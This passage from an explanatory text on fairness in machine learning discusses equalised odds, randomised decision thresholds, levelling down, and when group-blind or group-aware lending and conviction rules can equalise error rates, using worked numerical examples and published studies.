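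The most accurate yes-or-no rule accepts all of group A, refuses all of group B and ignores the reference. It is wrong 5% of the time. Its output contains no information beyond the applicant's group, so the only way to equalise its error rates is to accept the same share of both groups at random, which is wrong half the time. Accepting everyone with a favourable reference, regardless of group, also equalises the error rates and is wrong only 10% of the time.

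This is compatible with the optimality theorem because the bank discarded information when it reduced its estimates to a yes or a no. In group A, the true chance of repaying is 99% with a favourable reference and 68% without one; in group B, it is 32% with one and 1% without. Thresholds of 80% for group A and 20% for group B would accept exactly the people with favourable references.

Keeping the score doesn't always help, though. Woodworth and colleagues also consider a model that can use very few features. Because group membership is slightly more informative than the reference, the model may use group membership and drop the reference. Its score is then as useless for the correction as the yes-or-no rule was.

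They conclude that designers should build the constraint into training, and propose a two-step method. The designer first trains a model to be accurate while keeping the gaps in error rates small, then applies Hardt and colleagues' correction using fresh data. If the remaining gaps are at most two percentage points, removing them adds at most two points of error. The second step matters because a complex model can have small gaps in its training data and much larger ones among new applicants. Both steps need enough examples of every combination of group and outcome, even the rare ones.

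Woodworth and colleagues proved that training even a simple linear model to have equal error rates can take exponential time in the worst case, assuming that a certain problem in logic is hard. They suggest a weaker requirement that constrains only the correlations between score, group and outcome. This requirement is easy to satisfy for linear models with squared error, and correcting the best score after training is as accurate as imposing the requirement during training.

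### The objection to coin flips

Under the corrected rule for the three-score example, two people in group A who both score 90% can submit identical applications and get different decisions. Many people would call that unfair even if it equalises the error rates.

Agarwal and Deshpande (2022), in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, study demographic parity, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates separately. They show that, under each criterion, the most accurate group-aware rule uses thresholds that may be random, and that it can be more accurate than any rule without randomness. They also mention the practical problem that a random rule may give different answers to someone who asks twice.

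In *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024) object to giving everyone in a group who scores between its two thresholds the same chance, more than to the use of chance itself. Their example is a loan rule that meets equalised odds for Black and White applicants, using credit scores rescaled to run from 0 to 100. White applicants who score 25 and 49.5 have the same 50% chance of a loan, although the first is 6.6 times as likely to default. A White applicant who scores 24.5 has no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as one who scores 25. Black applicants who score between their own two thresholds have a 97.2% chance.

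No White applicant can have a 97.2% chance of acceptance, and no Black applicant can have a 50% chance. Small and colleagues consider this a separate kind of unfairness. Under their criterion of *equalised individual odds*, if some score in one group gives a certain chance of acceptance, some score in every other group must give the same chance. This requirement is weak because the scores that give that chance can still differ between groups.

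They solve this by replacing the flat step with a curve, so that the chance of acceptance rises gradually from 0 at the lower threshold to 1 at the upper one. They tried four shapes of curve and searched for thresholds that equalised the error rates with each. With the curves, the White applicant who scores 49.5 is between 2.6 and 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as the one who scores 25. Accuracy hardly changes. For White applicants, it was 82.42% with the flat step and between 82.43% and 82.44% with the curves.

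They also tested the method on COMPAS, the reoffending score, grouping people by both race and sex. Under fixed odds, White men with scores from 24 to 41 all had an 11.6% chance of being labelled high-risk, even though those at the top of the range were almost twice as likely to reoffend as those at the bottom. A straight-line curve removed the jumps, and accuracy for White men fell from 67.40% to 67.38%.

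*Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) supports the idea that the jumps are the problem, showing that a randomised rule can treat similar people similarly if it draws its threshold from a sufficiently spread-out distribution. Such a rule is equivalent to a gradual curve, because a person's chance of acceptance is the chance that the threshold falls below their score.

Even gradual curves can be steep. In the loan example, a Black applicant's chance of acceptance rises at its steepest by between 9 and 42 percentage points per point of credit score, depending on the curve. People with the same score can also still get different decisions. The method ensures similar treatment only within a group, because Small and colleagues assume that two people from different groups don't count as similar. Someone who thinks race should make no difference to a loan application would reject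 that assumption, and smoothing the odds doesn't address their objection.

### The objection that accuracy is levelled down

In the first example of this section, equalising the error rates made decisions about group A much worse without helping group B. The lender refused ten more of group A's good borrowers and approved five more who would default. Philosophers call this *levelling down* and use it as an objection to valuing equality for its own sake, because it is hard to see how a change can be an improvement if it harms some people and benefits nobody.

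Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that the problem is widespread. They imagine a cancer screening model that misses more future cancers among Black patients than among White patients. The designers can flag more Black patients for follow-up until the number of false alarms becomes unacceptable. If a gap remains, they can close it only by flagging fewer White patients. More cancers in White patients then go undetected, and Black patients are no better off.

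Levelling down happens because designers usually look for the most accurate model that satisfies the constraint. Changing decisions based on the least certain predictions reduces accuracy least, and both groups have some of those. Changing decisions only in the worse-off group would mean overruling more certain predictions. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found that both closed gaps partly by lowering the better-off group's rate. They acknowledge that these tests can't show whether the losses were necessary. Such losses are easy to miss because standard reports give only the gap between groups, not each group's rate.

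The three-score example shows how little it can take to tip the balance. With a shared threshold of 70%, the bank accepts 54% of good borrowers in group A and 30% in group B. The most profitable way to achieve equal opportunity is to cut group A to 30% as well, so 12 of its good borrowers lose their loans and nobody in group B gains one. The bank could instead raise group B to 54% by accepting about half of its applicants who score 50%. Profit would then be $5,120 instead of $5,333. For a saving of $213, the bank levels down. (Levelling up has victims of its own if defaulting hurts borrowers, because about seven more people in group B would default.)

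A designer who aims only to minimise loss may still avoid levelling down. *Fairness under Competition* (2025) shows that the best correction of a yes-or-no rule can bring both groups to either the higher or the lower of their original false negative rates, depending on the false positive rates.

Mittelstadt and colleagues would replace equality with a minimum rate for every group, such as a minimum true positive rate. Lowering one group's rate then never helps to satisfy the requirement. On a standard income dataset, they raised the rate of positive decisions for women to the men's level without changing the men's, with some additional loss of accuracy. *OxonFair* (2024), a software toolkit, offers both minimum rates and an option that forces levelling up. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) keeps equality as a goal but combines it with a baseline for each group, which also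 rules out levelling down.

Part of the apparent loss of accuracy may also come from biased data. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) considers training data that omit many of one group's positive cases or wrongly record them as negative. Under certain conditions, including that the other group is large and outcomes aren't too noisy, the rule that is most accurate on the biased data among those satisfying equal opportunity is also the most accurate of all rules on the true population. The constraint then reduces accuracy only as measured on the biased data.

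Hardt and colleagues defend equalised odds on the grounds that it improves incentives. When prediction is poor for one group and there is no constraint, that group's good borrowers usually bear the burden. Equalised odds shifts the burden to the bank, which can reduce it by collecting better data. Hardt and colleagues recommend using their correction only when better features and more data are no longer an option.

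The incentive can be strong. The yes-or-no rule in the earlier example was wrong about 20% of group A and 35% of group B. If group B made up a tenth of all applicants, and better data made the rule as accurate for group B as for group A, an unconstrained bank would reduce its overall error rate by only 1.5 percentage points. A bank bound by equalised odds would reduce it by 15 points, from 35% to 20%, because it could stop degrading its decisions about group A. However, the same bank would gain nothing from predicting group A better.

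Fu, Aseri and colleagues (2022), in *“Un”Fair Machine Learning Algorithms*, use an economic model to argue that the overall effect of requiring equal opportunity can be harmful. In the model, a firm chooses how much to spend on the accuracy of its algorithm, which separates good applicants from bad ones less well in the protected group. If the law requires equal opportunity instead of equal treatment, the firm has to turn away some relatively safe applicants from the other group or accept riskier ones from the protected group. This makes accuracy less profitable, so the firm spends less on it. Because the algorithm is then less accurate, the firm becomes more cautious and raises both groups' thresholds. When lending is risky enough, even the protected group gets fewer loans than it would under equal treatment.

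Fu and colleagues found that the firm still invests less even if past approvals improve future predictions, or if members of the protected group respond to equal opportunity by becoming better applicants. But the firm in their model buys accuracy for the algorithm as a whole, whereas Hardt and colleagues consider a lender that can spend money specifically on the group it predicts worst. Which argument fits a real lender depends largely on whether it can buy data that improves predictions for that group, and at what price.

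## When equal error rates make a rule ignore the group, and when they make it use the group

Separate thresholds equalise error rates by using each applicant's group, but the bank that lent to everyone with a favourable reference had equal error rates without knowing anyone's group. Whether a bank needs to use the group depends on how its evidence relates to the group among people with the same outcome. In the two cases with identical statistics that Hardt and colleagues constructed, the best equal-error rule makes exactly the same decisions, but the bank needs to know the group to make them in only one case.

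### Two cases with the same statistics

Suppose groups A and B are equally large, and 88% of group A would repay a loan compared with 12% of group B. Let G be +1 for group A and −1 for group B, and let Y be +1 for people who would repay and −1 for people who would default. (The exact base rates are 1/(1 + e⁻²) and 1/(1 + e²), which keeps the formulas short.)

In the *signal case*, the bank knows each applicant's group, or something that reveals it, such as the language they speak at home. It also has a signal S, perhaps a summary of past financial activity, which equals the outcome plus noise from a standard normal distribution:

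$$S = Y + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0,1).$$

In both groups, the signal averages +1 for good borrowers and −1 for future defaulters. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the best rule with equal error rates accepts everyone whose signal is above zero. In each group, this rule refuses the 15.9% of good borrowers whose noise is below −1 and accepts the 15.9% of defaulters whose noise is above +1.

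A bank that cares only about accuracy would also use the group. By Bayes' rule, an applicant's chance of repaying is

$$\Pr(Y=+1\mid S,G)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2(S+G)}},$$

which is above 50% when S + G is above zero. Accepting everyone over 50% means accepting signals above −1 in group A and above +1 in group B. Only 8.0% of decisions are then wrong, but the false positive rate is 50% in group A and 2.3% in group B, while the false negative rate is 2.3% in group A and 50% in group B.

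In the *income case*, the bank has one feature, income, on a scale where zero means a 50% chance of repaying. Within each group, income has the same distribution as S + G had in the signal case. The chance of repaying depends only on income, through the same formula with income in place of S + G. The most accurate rule therefore ignores the group and accepts everyone with an income above zero. To make the equal-error decisions, the bank has to subtract the group code from income, which sets the cut-off at 1 in group A and −1 in group B.

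| | Equal error rates | Shared 50% threshold on the chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|
| Signal case: accept if | Signal above 0 | Signal above −1 in A, above 1 in B |
| Income case: accept if | Income above 1 in A, above −1 in B | Income above 0 |
| False positive rate, A / B | 15.9% / 15.9% | 50.0% / 2.3% |
| False negative rate, A / B | 15.9% / 15.9% | 2.3% / 50.0% |
| Wrong decisions | 15.9% | 8.0% |

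Each rule is group-blind in one case and group-aware in the other. Oblivious tests like equalised odds give the same result in both cases. Adding the features to the test wouldn't help much, because a dataset could contain the group G, the signal S and an income equal to S + G, and both causal stories would fit it. *Classification*, a chapter in Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, gives another example, in which a gap in acceptance rates might come from a spiteful lender or from inequality that existed before anyone applied.

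Which case applies matters to applicants. In both cases, the equal-error rule refuses someone in group A with an 85% chance of repaying and accepts someone in group B with a 15% chance. In the signal case, their signals are −0.13 and +0.13, so the applicant from group B has the slightly better financial record, and the other applicant's higher chance of repaying comes entirely from belonging to group A. In the income case, their incomes are 0.87 and −0.87, and the bank refuses the richer and safer applicant because of their group.

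Hardt and colleagues say that the accurate score in the signal case seems to be "profiling", and they call the adjustment in the income case a form of "corrective discrimination". They defend the adjustment because, they argue, income exaggerates the difference between the groups and the adjustment compensates for this. In their example, the correlation with group is 0.83 for income and 0.76 for repayment.

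### Why a group-blind rule is useless in the income case

One might hope that a cleverer group-blind rule could equalise the error rates in the income case, perhaps by accepting an unusual set of incomes. None can do so and still be of any use. Income has a standard deviation of 1 among people with the same group and outcome, and these averages:

| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2 | 0 |
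| Group B | 0 | −2 |

Defaulters in group A and good borrowers in group B have exactly the same distribution of income. A rule that sees only income must accept the same share of each, even if it flips coins:

$$\text{FPR}_A=\text{TPR}_B.$$

If the error rates are equal across groups, the FPR in group A is the common false positive rate and the TPR in group B is the common true positive rate, so these two common rates are equal. The rule then accepts the same share of good borrowers as of defaulters. Since half of all applicants would repay, half of its decisions are wrong whatever that share is.

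Such a rule can follow a fixed formula rather than a lottery. For example, a bank could accept people with incomes from −2 to −1, from 0 to 1, from 2 to 3, and so on. These bands start 2 apart and every average in the table is a multiple of 2, so the rule accepts half of the people in each cell. It therefore has equal error rates, but it doesn't predict the outcome.

The same equation applies when the error rates are only roughly equal. In group B, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate equals the gap between the two groups' false positive rates. In group A, it equals the gap between their true positive rates. If a group-blind rule narrows both gaps to five percentage points, its decisions separate good borrowers from defaulters by only five points in each group, compared with 68 points under the group-aware rule.

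A blind rule still fails under equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates. Group A's defaulters have incomes like those of group B's good borrowers, so a blind rule approves both at the same rate. Equal opportunity requires it to approve group A's good borrowers at that rate too. The rule therefore approves good borrowers and defaulters equally often in group A, although it can still approve good borrowers more often in group B.

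The exact match between two cells makes the proof short, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Suppose group membership shifted income by 0.9 instead of 1. Group A's defaulters would then average −0.1 and group B's good borrowers +0.1. A group-blind rule's acceptance rates for those two populations can differ by at most 8 percentage points. If the rule also has equal error rates, its acceptance rate for good borrowers can therefore be at most 8 points higher than its rate for defaulters. With a rule that subtracts the right amount from income for each group, the difference could still be 68 points.

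### Simpler and stranger examples

Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, give an exact condition for a deterministic rule to have equal error rates. Among people with the same outcome, the feature values the rule accepts must have the same total probability in every group. The accepted values may differ between groups.

One of their examples has a single yes-or-no feature. In group A, 80% of people with a positive outcome have it, as do 30% of those with a negative outcome. In group B, the figures are 20% and 70%, so having the feature suggests a positive outcome in group A and a negative one in group B. Accepting group A applicants who have it and group B applicants who lack it gives a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 30% in both groups. A group-blind rule can only accept people with the feature with some probability p and people without it with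 some probability q. The true positive rates then differ by 0.6 × (p − q), so they match only if p equals q, which means everyone has the same chance of being accepted, with or without the feature.

Tang and Zhang see no reason to expect such neat numbers in practice. If the figures for group A are 60% and 40% instead, no fixed rule has equal error rates except accepting everyone or no one, even if it uses the group. To equalise the error rates any other way, the bank must both use the group and randomise some decisions. With the base rates in their example, it can then be right at most 60% of the time, whereas the most accurate rule accepts all of group A and none of group B and is right 70% of the time. They also trained models on 500 simulated cases of this kind. Randomisation cut the gap in error rates from 34 percentage points to 3, while accuracy fell from 55% to 54%.

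So far the equal-error rule has used the group only to help the group with the lower base rate. It can also go the other way. Suppose the bank wants to predict an amount, such as how much each applicant will pay back, and the amount is

$$\text{amount} = \text{savings} + G + \text{noise}.$$

Savings and noise are normally distributed with a variance of 1, and savings are independent of the group. Ranking people by savings alone still violates equalised odds. Among people who pay back the same amount, those in group A have lower savings on average, and so lower scores, because their group's advantage made up part of the amount. By Tang and Zhang's formula for linear models, equalised odds requires the bank to use savings + G/2, which gives a bonus to the group that was already ahead.

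In their general model, the group can affect both the measured feature and other, unmeasured causes of the outcome. These two effects pull the correction in opposite directions, and a group-blind linear score satisfies equalised odds only if they balance. They prove that if at most one of the two noise terms is normal, no linear combination of the feature and the group satisfies equalised odds. A feature that is independent of the group can therefore fail equalised odds. The blind rule needs the feature to be independent of the group among people with the same outcome.

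### Does the signal case really force blindness?

In the signal case, the best equal-error rule ignores the group. Hardt and colleagues go further in their proof and write that any score with equal error rates in this case "cannot depend on" the feature that reveals the group. They reason that the signal is independent of the group given the outcome, so a score that used the group would depend on the group given the outcome.

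A rule can treat groups differently and still have equal error rates. Suppose each applicant takes two tests, and each test result equals the outcome, coded as 1 or −1, plus its own independent standard normal noise. The bank uses only the first test for group A and only the second for group B, accepting results above zero. The false positive and false negative rates are then both 15.9% in each group. Yet the bank must know an applicant's group to decide which test to read, and two applicants with identical results on both tests can get different decisions because of their groups.

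A rule can use the group and still have equal error rates even when there is only one signal, as in Hardt and colleagues' case. Suppose the bank tosses a coin in group A to decide whether to use the signal or to settle the case with a second coin toss. In group B, it uses the signal normally when the signal lies within 1.95 of zero and does the opposite of what the signal suggests when it lies further out. Neither method is a sensible way to lend money, but the false positive and false negative rates are all about 33% in both groups, and the rule clearly depends on the group.

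In the signal case, the bank gains nothing by using the group. Given any group-aware rule with equal error rates, the bank can toss a coin for each applicant and apply either group A's procedure or group B's, without asking which group the applicant belongs to. The error rates don't change, because signals have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome, so equal error rates *permit* a group-blind rule here.

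Blindness is *forced* only when the bank also wants the best error rates its evidence allows. The reason is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 about statistical tests. Think of the false positive rate as a budget. Accepting a particular signal value uses up part of the budget, because some defaulters have that value, and in return the bank accepts the good borrowers who have it. To get the highest true positive rate for the budget, it should begin with the values that are most common among good borrowers relative to defaulters. This ratio is called the *likelihood ratio*, and for the single signal it is

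$$\frac{\Pr(S\mid Y=+1)}{\Pr(S\mid Y=-1)}=e^{2S}.$$

The likelihood ratio rises with the signal S, so the best rule at any false positive rate is a cut-off on S. The lemma also implies that any other rule with the same two error rates must make the same decisions, except on ties or on signals with zero probability. The likelihood ratio is the same function in both groups, and equal false positive rates fix the same cut-off. A rule with the best attainable error rates in both groups must therefore treat the groups alike.

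The two-test rule can use the group and still have equal error rates because it doesn't use all the evidence. The likelihood ratio for both tests together depends on their sum, and a group-blind rule that accepts everyone whose sum is above zero has error rates of 7.9% instead of 15.9%. Even the best rules can sometimes use the group when different evidence has the same likelihood ratio. For example, if two kinds of reference are equally common and equally informative, and the bank needs to accept only one kind to reach its chosen error rates, it can accept one kind in group A and the other in group B.

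In the income case, the lemma forces the bank to use the group. The likelihood ratio within group A is one at an income of 1, and within group B it is one at an income of −1. A given income is stronger evidence of repayment for someone in group B, relative to others in the same group, and the best equal-error rule has to take that into account. (If the groups' ROC curves differ, an equal-error rule usually falls short of the best attainable rates in the better-predicted group, so the uniqueness argument doesn't apply there.)

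Some causal models rest on an assumption called *faithfulness*, which rules out cases like the two tests because it says that independence never results from effects that cancel out exactly. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023) uses this assumption to work out when equalised odds corresponds to counterfactual fairness, the idea that a prediction would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. Faithfulness is reasonable for relationships that nobody planned, since exact cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence. It is much less reasonable for a rule that someone has tuned to have equal error rates, because the person tuning it may make effects cancel exactly on purpose, for example by subtracting the group code from income.

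### When people respond to the rule

The argument so far takes outcomes as given, in which case a lender or court that only wants accuracy has good reason to use base rates. Jung, Kannan and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior*, consider what changes when people choose their outcome after seeing the rule. In their example, a positive outcome now means that someone committed a crime, and a positive decision means that a court finds them guilty.

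Each person decides whether to commit a crime. Committing it brings a benefit b, while staying innocent brings a benefit w, such as the value of a legal job. Anyone the court finds guilty, rightly or wrongly, suffers a penalty k. These amounts vary between people, and their distribution can differ between groups. The court sees the person's group and a noisy signal of guilt, and it announces its decision rule in advance. For now, the signal's distribution depends only on whether the person is guilty.

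Someone commits the crime if

$$b-k\,\text{TPR}\ \ge\ w-k\,\text{FPR}, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \text{TPR}-\text{FPR}\ \le\ \frac{b-w}{k}.$$

The difference TPR − FPR is the *deterrent*, or how much committing the crime raises a person's probability of conviction. False convictions weaken it, because people who may go to prison anyway have less reason to stay innocent. The right-hand side is the person's net gain from crime as a share of the penalty. As the deterrent grows, a group's crime rate falls or stays the same.

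Jung and colleagues' main theorem states that the rule that minimises total crime has equal false positive and false negative rates. The proof takes a few lines:

1. The court can set its rule for each group separately, so it minimises total crime by minimising crime within each group.
2. Within a group, it does so by making the deterrent as large as possible.
3. Let f₁(s) be how common a signal s is among the guilty and f₀(s) how common it is among the innocent. Convicting people with that signal adds f₁(s) − f₀(s) to the deterrent, so the court should convict whenever f₁(s) is at least f₀(s).
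4. That instruction doesn't mention benefits, legal jobs or crime rates, which are the only things that differ between the groups. The best rule is therefore the same for both, and so are its error rates.

If higher signals always point more strongly to guilt, the rule is a single threshold on the signal. That threshold corresponds to a different probability of guilt in each group, because the probability also depends on the group's crime rate. A signal at the threshold is equally common among the guilty and the innocent, so a person with that signal is as likely to be guilty as the average member of their group. The court therefore convicts people whose probability of guilt is above 88% in a group where 88% offend, and above 12% in a group where 12% do.

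A shared probability threshold deters crime less than a shared signal threshold. Suppose signals average +1 for the guilty and −1 for the innocent, with standard normal noise, and crime rates settle at 88% in one group and 12% in the other. If the court convicts anyone more likely guilty than not, it convicts 97.7% of the guilty and 50% of the innocent in the high-crime group, and 50% of the guilty and 2.3% of the innocent in the low-crime group (second column of the table above). In both groups, committing a crime raises a person's chance of conviction by 47.7 percentage points. Convicting everyone with a signal above zero increases this deterrent to 68.3 points in both groups. Someone whose net gain from crime is half the penalty would therefore commit the crime under the probability threshold but not under the signal threshold.

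Jung and colleagues explain the result by pointing out that no individual can change their group's crime rate, so a rule that uses it rewards and punishes people for something other than their behaviour. But once people have made their choices, the group's crime rate is still informative about guilt, and a court that wanted accurate verdicts would be tempted to use it. The result therefore requires the court to commit in advance to ignoring it.

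This model has a serious weakness when applied to criminal justice because the court counts only crimes and gives no weight to wrongful convictions. With the normal signals above, it convicts 15.9% of innocent people. In a group where 5% offend, about 78% of those it convicts would be innocent. A court that also gave weight to wrongful convictions would need to know how many innocent people each group contains and how strongly people respond to the deterrent. The fourth step of the proof would then fail, and the best thresholds would generally differ between groups. The argument is stronger for settings like tax audits or loan conditions, where mistakes do less harm and deterrence is a larger part of the purpose.

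The theorem still holds when Jung and colleagues add police who choose how intensively to inspect each group and who want as many successful inspections as possible. The court's best rule then has equal error rates among the people the police inspect. This is a weaker kind of equality, because innocent people in a group inspected twice as often are still twice as likely to be convicted.

### When one group's signals are noisier

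The proof assumed that the guilty have the same distribution of signals in both groups, and so do the innocent. Suppose instead that signals average +1 for the guilty and −1 for the innocent, as before, but the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in group A and 2 in group B. The court still maximises the deterrent in each group by convicting people with signals above zero. The false positive and false negative rates are now both 15.9% in group A and both 30.9% in group B. The crime-minimising rule happens to remain group-blind, but its error rates are no longer equal across the groups.

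Equalising both error rates would lower group A's deterrent from 68.3 points to group B's 38.3. Equalising just one error rate lowers the deterrents much less. For instance, if the court convicts 20% of innocent people in each group, the deterrents are 67.7 points for group A and 36.3 for group B, compared with 68.3 and 38.3 under the best rule.

Jung and colleagues prove a general version for signals whose distributions have the same shape in both groups but differ in location, spread and the effect of guilt. If the effect of guilt divided by the spread is the same in both groups, the crime-minimising rule still has equal error rates, although the court may have to use the group to achieve them. For example, if group B's signals are all one point higher, its threshold must be one point higher too. If the ratio differs between groups, equalising either error rate alone leads to less crime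 than equalising the deterrent, but both constraints lead to more crime than the unconstrained best rule.

Even groups with equally strong deterrents can have unequal error rates. Jung and colleagues give an example in which the noise in group A has a long tail on one side, and the noise in group B is its mirror image. The greatest possible deterrent is the same in both groups, but achieving it leads the court to make more false convictions in one group and miss more offenders in the other.

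They acknowledge that signals probably never mean exactly the same thing in every group, and that courts rarely see signals at equal rates across groups. They suggest using unequal error rates as a diagnostic. If people do respond to the rule and the error rates still differ, either the rule isn't deterring as much crime as it could or something earlier in the process is unequal, such as policing or the quality of the evidence. In the second case, they think it may be premature to correct the rule before examining the evidence it relies on.

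*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* starts from a similar model but allows signals to differ by group, and it shows another way group membership can matter. People choose whether to comply with a requirement, and the value to them of a favourable decision is called the *stakes*. They comply if the cost is no more than the stakes times TPR − FPR. Equal error rates and equal stakes therefore give everyone the same incentive, but if complying is harder for one group, compliance rates differ, and so does precision.

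Suppose compliance costs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 in group A and 1 in group B, and that TPR − FPR is 0.683 in both groups. For both groups to comply at the same rate, the stakes for group B must be higher by 1/0.683, or about 1.46. With stakes of 1 for group A and 2.46 for group B, about 75% of each group complies, and the groups have equal error rates and equal precision. When one group's costs are higher throughout, no informative rule with equal error rates can also equalise precision unless the stakes differ. The institution must therefore know each person's group to set the reward or fine, even if its decisions are group-blind.

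## What happens when a group-blind rule is made to equalise errors

A bank that can't use an applicant's group in its decisions, often for legal reasons, may still know the groups of its past borrowers. It can use those records to train a rule that takes only other features as inputs but is chosen to equalise error rates across groups. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, call this a *disparate learning process*. It seems to give the bank both a group-blind rule and equal errors, but how well it works depends largely on how much the other features reveal about the group.

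### The best blind rule for equal opportunity

In *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, Hou and Zhang (2024) derive the most accurate rule that keeps the gap between two groups' true positive rates within a chosen limit, both for a bank that sees the group and for one that doesn't.

Suppose both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and let r(x) be the chance that an applicant with features x would repay. Accepting the applicant is right with probability r(x) and refusing with probability 1 − r(x), so accepting rather than refusing changes expected accuracy by 2r(x) − 1.

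Accepting the applicant also affects the gap. Among good borrowers with features x, let a(x) be the share who belong to group A. Let P_A be the share of all applicants who are good borrowers from group A, and P_B the share who are good borrowers from group B. Accepting people with features x then widens the gap in group A's favour in proportion to r(x)s(x), where

$$s(x)=\frac{a(x)}{P_A}-\frac{1-a(x)}{P_B}.$$

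This is positive when the features are more typical of group A's good borrowers than of group B's. The bank puts a price λ on the gap and accepts the applicant if 2r(x) − 1 is greater than λr(x)s(x). As long as λs(x) is below 2, that means accepting when

$$r(x)>\frac{1}{2-\lambda\, s(x)}.$$

When λ = 0, the threshold is the ordinary 50%. If group A has the higher true positive rate, the bank raises λ until the gap is within the limit.

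For example, suppose a quarter of all applicants are good borrowers from group A, another quarter are good borrowers from group B, and λ is 0.1:

| Share of good borrowers with these features who are in group A | Chance of repaying needed for a loan |
|---|---|
| 100% | 62.5% |
| 75% | 55.6% |
| 50% | 50.0% |
| 25% | 45.5% |
| 0% | 41.7% |

A bank that knows each applicant's group needs only two thresholds, one for each group, which are the top and bottom rows. A group-blind bank's threshold varies with how closely the applicant's features resemble those of each group. Two people who both have a 53% chance of repaying can therefore get different decisions because one has features more common in group A.

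When the features are weak predictors of group, the threshold hardly moves, so the bank has to set a much higher λ. For example, if a(x) always lies between 45% and 55%, λ must be 1 before anybody faces a threshold of 62.5%. Hou and Zhang prove that λ never exceeds 1 for the best group-aware rule. For a blind rule, it can be as large as about 1 divided by the permitted gap, which is about 50 when that gap is two percentage points.

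*Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) derives the same kind of rule from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, and also gives the version for equal false positive rates. It proves that each further point taken off the gap lowers accuracy by at least as much as the point before it. Equalised odds needs two penalties, one for the gap in true positive rates and one for the gap in false positive rates. Zeng and colleagues derive this rule for group-aware decisions, and Hou and Zhang cover blind rules and more than two groups. Xian and Zhao, whose method Hou and Zhang describe, also allow more than two possible outcomes, but their method must solve a linear programme for every new applicant.

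### What it costs to guess the group

Even the best possible blind rule may be less accurate than the best group-aware rule. In addition, a bank has to learn its rule from a limited number of past borrowers, and learning a blind rule can be harder. Hou and Zhang measure this second cost by comparing a trained rule with the best rule of the same kind. With N past borrowers, the extra error of a blind rule in the worst case is roughly

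$$\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt N}+(\lambda\, e_G)^{1+\gamma}+\big((1+\lambda)\,e_Y\big)^{1+\gamma}.$$

Here e_Y is the error in estimating people's chances of repaying, e_G is the error in estimating their group from their features, and γ is larger when fewer applicants are close to the cut-off. The middle term arises only because the bank has to guess each applicant's group. A large λ magnifies all three terms, but λ stays small for a group-aware rule.

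Since λ can be about 1 divided by the permitted gap, the middle term stops shrinking once the permitted gap is as small as e_G, and the bound is then a constant. For some populations, every training method that reliably stays within the limit is worse than the best blind rule by a fixed amount. More data reduces e_G, but slowly. With five features and a fairly smooth relationship between features and group, e_G shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/7), so halving it takes 128 times as many borrowers.

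These are worst cases, so it is useful to see what happens in particular ones. In a simulation with five features, Hou and Zhang trained rules on 1,000 people, adjusted them on another 1,000, and repeated this 100 times. These were the error rates:

| Permitted gap in true positive rates | Best blind rule | Trained blind rule | Best group-aware rule | Trained group-aware rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
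| 20 points | 21.7% | 25.3% | 15.5% | 17.0% |
| 14 points | 23.5% | 28.6% | 15.7% | 17.5% |
| 8 points | 26.3% | 31.2% | 16.1% | 18.3% |

Tightening the limit from 20 points to 8 adds 4.6 points to the error of the best blind rule and only 0.6 to that of the best group-aware rule. The trained rules are further from the best ones partly because the training method uses a target below the limit as a safety margin. At the 8-point limit, the trained blind rule had an average gap of 4.3 points. A method from Zeng and colleagues that uses the limit as its target had a lower error of 27.2%, but its average gap was 9.7 points, and the gap exceeded 20 points in one run in twenty.

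On real data, making the rule group-blind barely affected its accuracy. Hou and Zhang used census records of 48,842 people to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, while limiting the gap in true positive rates between men and women. When they tightened the limit from 10 percentage points to 4, the blind rule's average gap fell from 6.9 points to 2.8, and its error rate rose from 15.0% to 15.1%. The group-aware rule had the same error rates. Perhaps features such as marital status already contained most of the information about sex that the rule needed, or perhaps the original gap was small enough to correct with little loss of accuracy.

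### When one group's evidence is slightly worse

A blind rule can also fail completely on data that looks harmless. *Beyond Blackwell* (van Rooyen, 2026) gives an example with two equally large groups, in each of which half the applicants would repay. The bank's only evidence is a report that predicts whether an applicant will repay. The report is always right for group A and wrong 10% of the time for group B. A bank that follows the report is wrong about 5% of all applicants, and no other group-blind rule would be more accurate.

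Its error rates are unequal, though, at zero in group A and 10% in group B. Suppose a blind bank tries to fix this by accepting people with favourable reports with probability f and people with unfavourable reports with probability u. It accepts a share f of group A's good borrowers and 0.9f + 0.1u of group B's. These are equal only if

$$f=0.9f+0.1u, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad f=u.$$

The bank must therefore ignore the report, and half of its decisions are wrong. The calculation uses only true positive rates, so requiring equal opportunity is enough to make the report useless.

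A bank that knows the group can do much better. It can follow the report in group B and reverse it at random 10% of the time in group A. Both error rates are then 10% in both groups, and so is the overall error. No rule with equal error rates can improve on this. In group B, the false positive and false negative rates must add up to at least 20%, because no use of the report is more accurate than following it. Equalised odds requires the same total in group A, and since half of the applicants would repay, the overall error is half of that total, or at least 10%.

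Allowing a small gap doesn't help the blind bank much. The gap is 0.1 × (f − u), so with a five-point gap the bank can set f 0.5 above u, for example at 0.75 and 0.25, which gives an error of 27.5%. Reducing the gap by one percentage point adds 4.5 points of error for the blind bank (λ in the earlier formula) and 0.5 points for the group-aware one.

A group-blind rule can equalise errors even when the report it relies on is noisy. If the report were wrong 5% of the time in both groups, the bank could follow it, make mistakes at that same rate in each group, and meet equalised odds without knowing anyone's group.

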